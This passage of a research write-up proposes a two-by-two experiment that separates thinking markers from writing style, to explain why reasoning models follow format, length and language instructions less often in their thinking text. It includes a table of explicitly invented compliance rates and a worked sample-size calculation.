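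Some of the loss may have other causes. A language model compared 100 rewritten mathematics texts with the originals and judged the reasoning equivalent in 93, so a few had probably lost content. The rewriting also replaced all the text so far, whereas the other alterations affected only the latest step. The new text also came from another model, which may matter as much as its style. A simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell rewritten from original text with up to 99.6% accuracy, but that doesn't show which difference it had detected.

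Von Recum and colleagues measured accuracy rather than compliance, but their results show how restyling could change measured compliance simply by changing the length of the text. After the change of style, the thinking text became 22% to 62% shorter in seven of the nine models and more than tripled in length in the other two. If each sentence has a 99% chance of containing no comma, shortening a text by 60%, from 300 sentences to 120, raises its chance of complying with a ban on commas from 5% to 30%, even though the chance for each sentence is unchanged.

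### A two-by-two experiment

A decisive experiment would vary the marker and the style independently. In its four conditions, the model would write either notes or an explanation, either between its thinking markers or in the response. When the model writes in the response, an empty thinking block would ensure that it also reasons there.

Researchers could set the style of the thinking text by supplying its first few words, such as "Okay, so" or "To solve this problem, we need to", and letting the model continue. They can't set it with an instruction such as "write your thinking as an explanation", because the model may ignore instructions about its thinking text. Von Recum and colleagues' results suggest that the style of the opening would persist. An opening can also affect compliance in ways unrelated to style, so each style should have several openings, and judges who don't know the condition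 should check that the finished texts differ in style. Both styles should include checks of the working, or the explanations may be less accurate merely because they contain less doubt.

The instructions should be ones that don't disturb the reasoning:

- For *format*, the model could end with a set sentence, as in ReasonIF's disclaimer items.
- For *length*, researchers could use ReasonIF's kind of word limit but set it separately for each condition, so that a model that ignored it would pass 20% of the time in all four. The questions should be easy enough that a short solution is sufficient.
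- For *language*, the model could reason in French. A supplied opening causes trouble here, because English words invite more English and French words give the answer away. It would be better to train one copy of the model on notes and another on explanations, with no instructions about thinking text in either set.

Every condition should use the same questions so that difficulty is equal. Researchers should choose questions that, without an instruction, produce texts of about the same length in all four conditions. This is better than discarding texts of unequal length afterward. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, matching answer lengths to within 10% left only 24% of the pairs, and those may not have been typical. Researchers should also record whether each answer is correct, to catch a model that satisfies the rule by doing less work.

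The table gives invented compliance rates for the word limit under each explanation. A rate of 20% means that the instruction has no effect.

| Explanation | Notes, thinking markers | Explanation, thinking markers | Notes, response | Explanation, response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register (style) | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| No reward | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Interference | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
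| Misreading | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Fading | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If register is the cause and style determines register, compliance should depend on the wording wherever the text appears, whereas if lack of reward is the cause, it should depend on the marker. If interference is the cause, compliance should be high everywhere, because a harmless rule causes no interference. If fading is the cause, all four compliance rates should be equal because the texts are equally long, and all four should rise if the researchers repeat the experiment with shorter texts.

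Misreading and a lack of reward predict the same rates. When there is no thinking text, the rule can only cover the response, so the model can't apply it to the wrong text. Researchers could separate the two explanations by rewording the instruction to name the thinking markers. If misreading is the cause, compliance between those markers should rise to 60%. A similar rewording by Kwon and colleagues made no significant difference in three models, which favors a lack of reward.

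Real results would probably be less clear-cut. If a model combines the marker and the style into one estimate of what it is writing, and gives style more weight, as the role probes suggest, the four rates might be 20%, 50%, 30% and 60%. But the same numbers could appear if style and past rewards had separate effects. The experiment can measure how much each change contributes, but a mixed result wouldn't prove that a single sense of register causes both effects.

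These four conditions also would not test the recipient version of the hypothesis. To test it, half of the prompts in each condition could say that a named person will receive the whole text. If that version is right, those prompts should increase compliance even when the notes remain terse.

The number of texts needed depends on the size of the difference. Suppose the true compliance rates in two conditions are *c*₁ = 0.2 and *c*₂ = 0.4, with a mean of *c̄* = 0.3. A standard formula for the number of texts per condition is

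*n* = [1.96 √(2*c̄*(1 − *c̄*)) + 0.84 √(*c*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *c*₂(1 − *c*₂))]² / (*c*₂ − *c*₁)².

The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a difference where there is none at 5%. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% *power*, meaning that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The square roots are √0.42, or 0.648, and √0.40, or 0.632, so

*n* = (1.270 + 0.531)² / 0.04 ≈ 81.

That makes about 81 texts per condition, or 324 for all four. ReasonIF has only about 50 items for each type of instruction, enough to detect the same difference about 60% of the time. Telling 20% from 30% would take about 293 texts per condition. The formula assumes independent texts, so ten attempts at one question don't count as ten independent texts. Using the same questions in every condition can reduce the number needed, if researchers analyze the results as matched sets.

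Researchers may also want to know whether restyling helps more in one position than in the other. This is harder to answer because it compares two differences. If three conditions had a rate of 20% and the fourth had 40%, researchers would need about 141 texts per condition, or 1,692 per model with three types of instruction. For comparison, Von Recum and colleagues generated about 2.9 million continuations for nine models.
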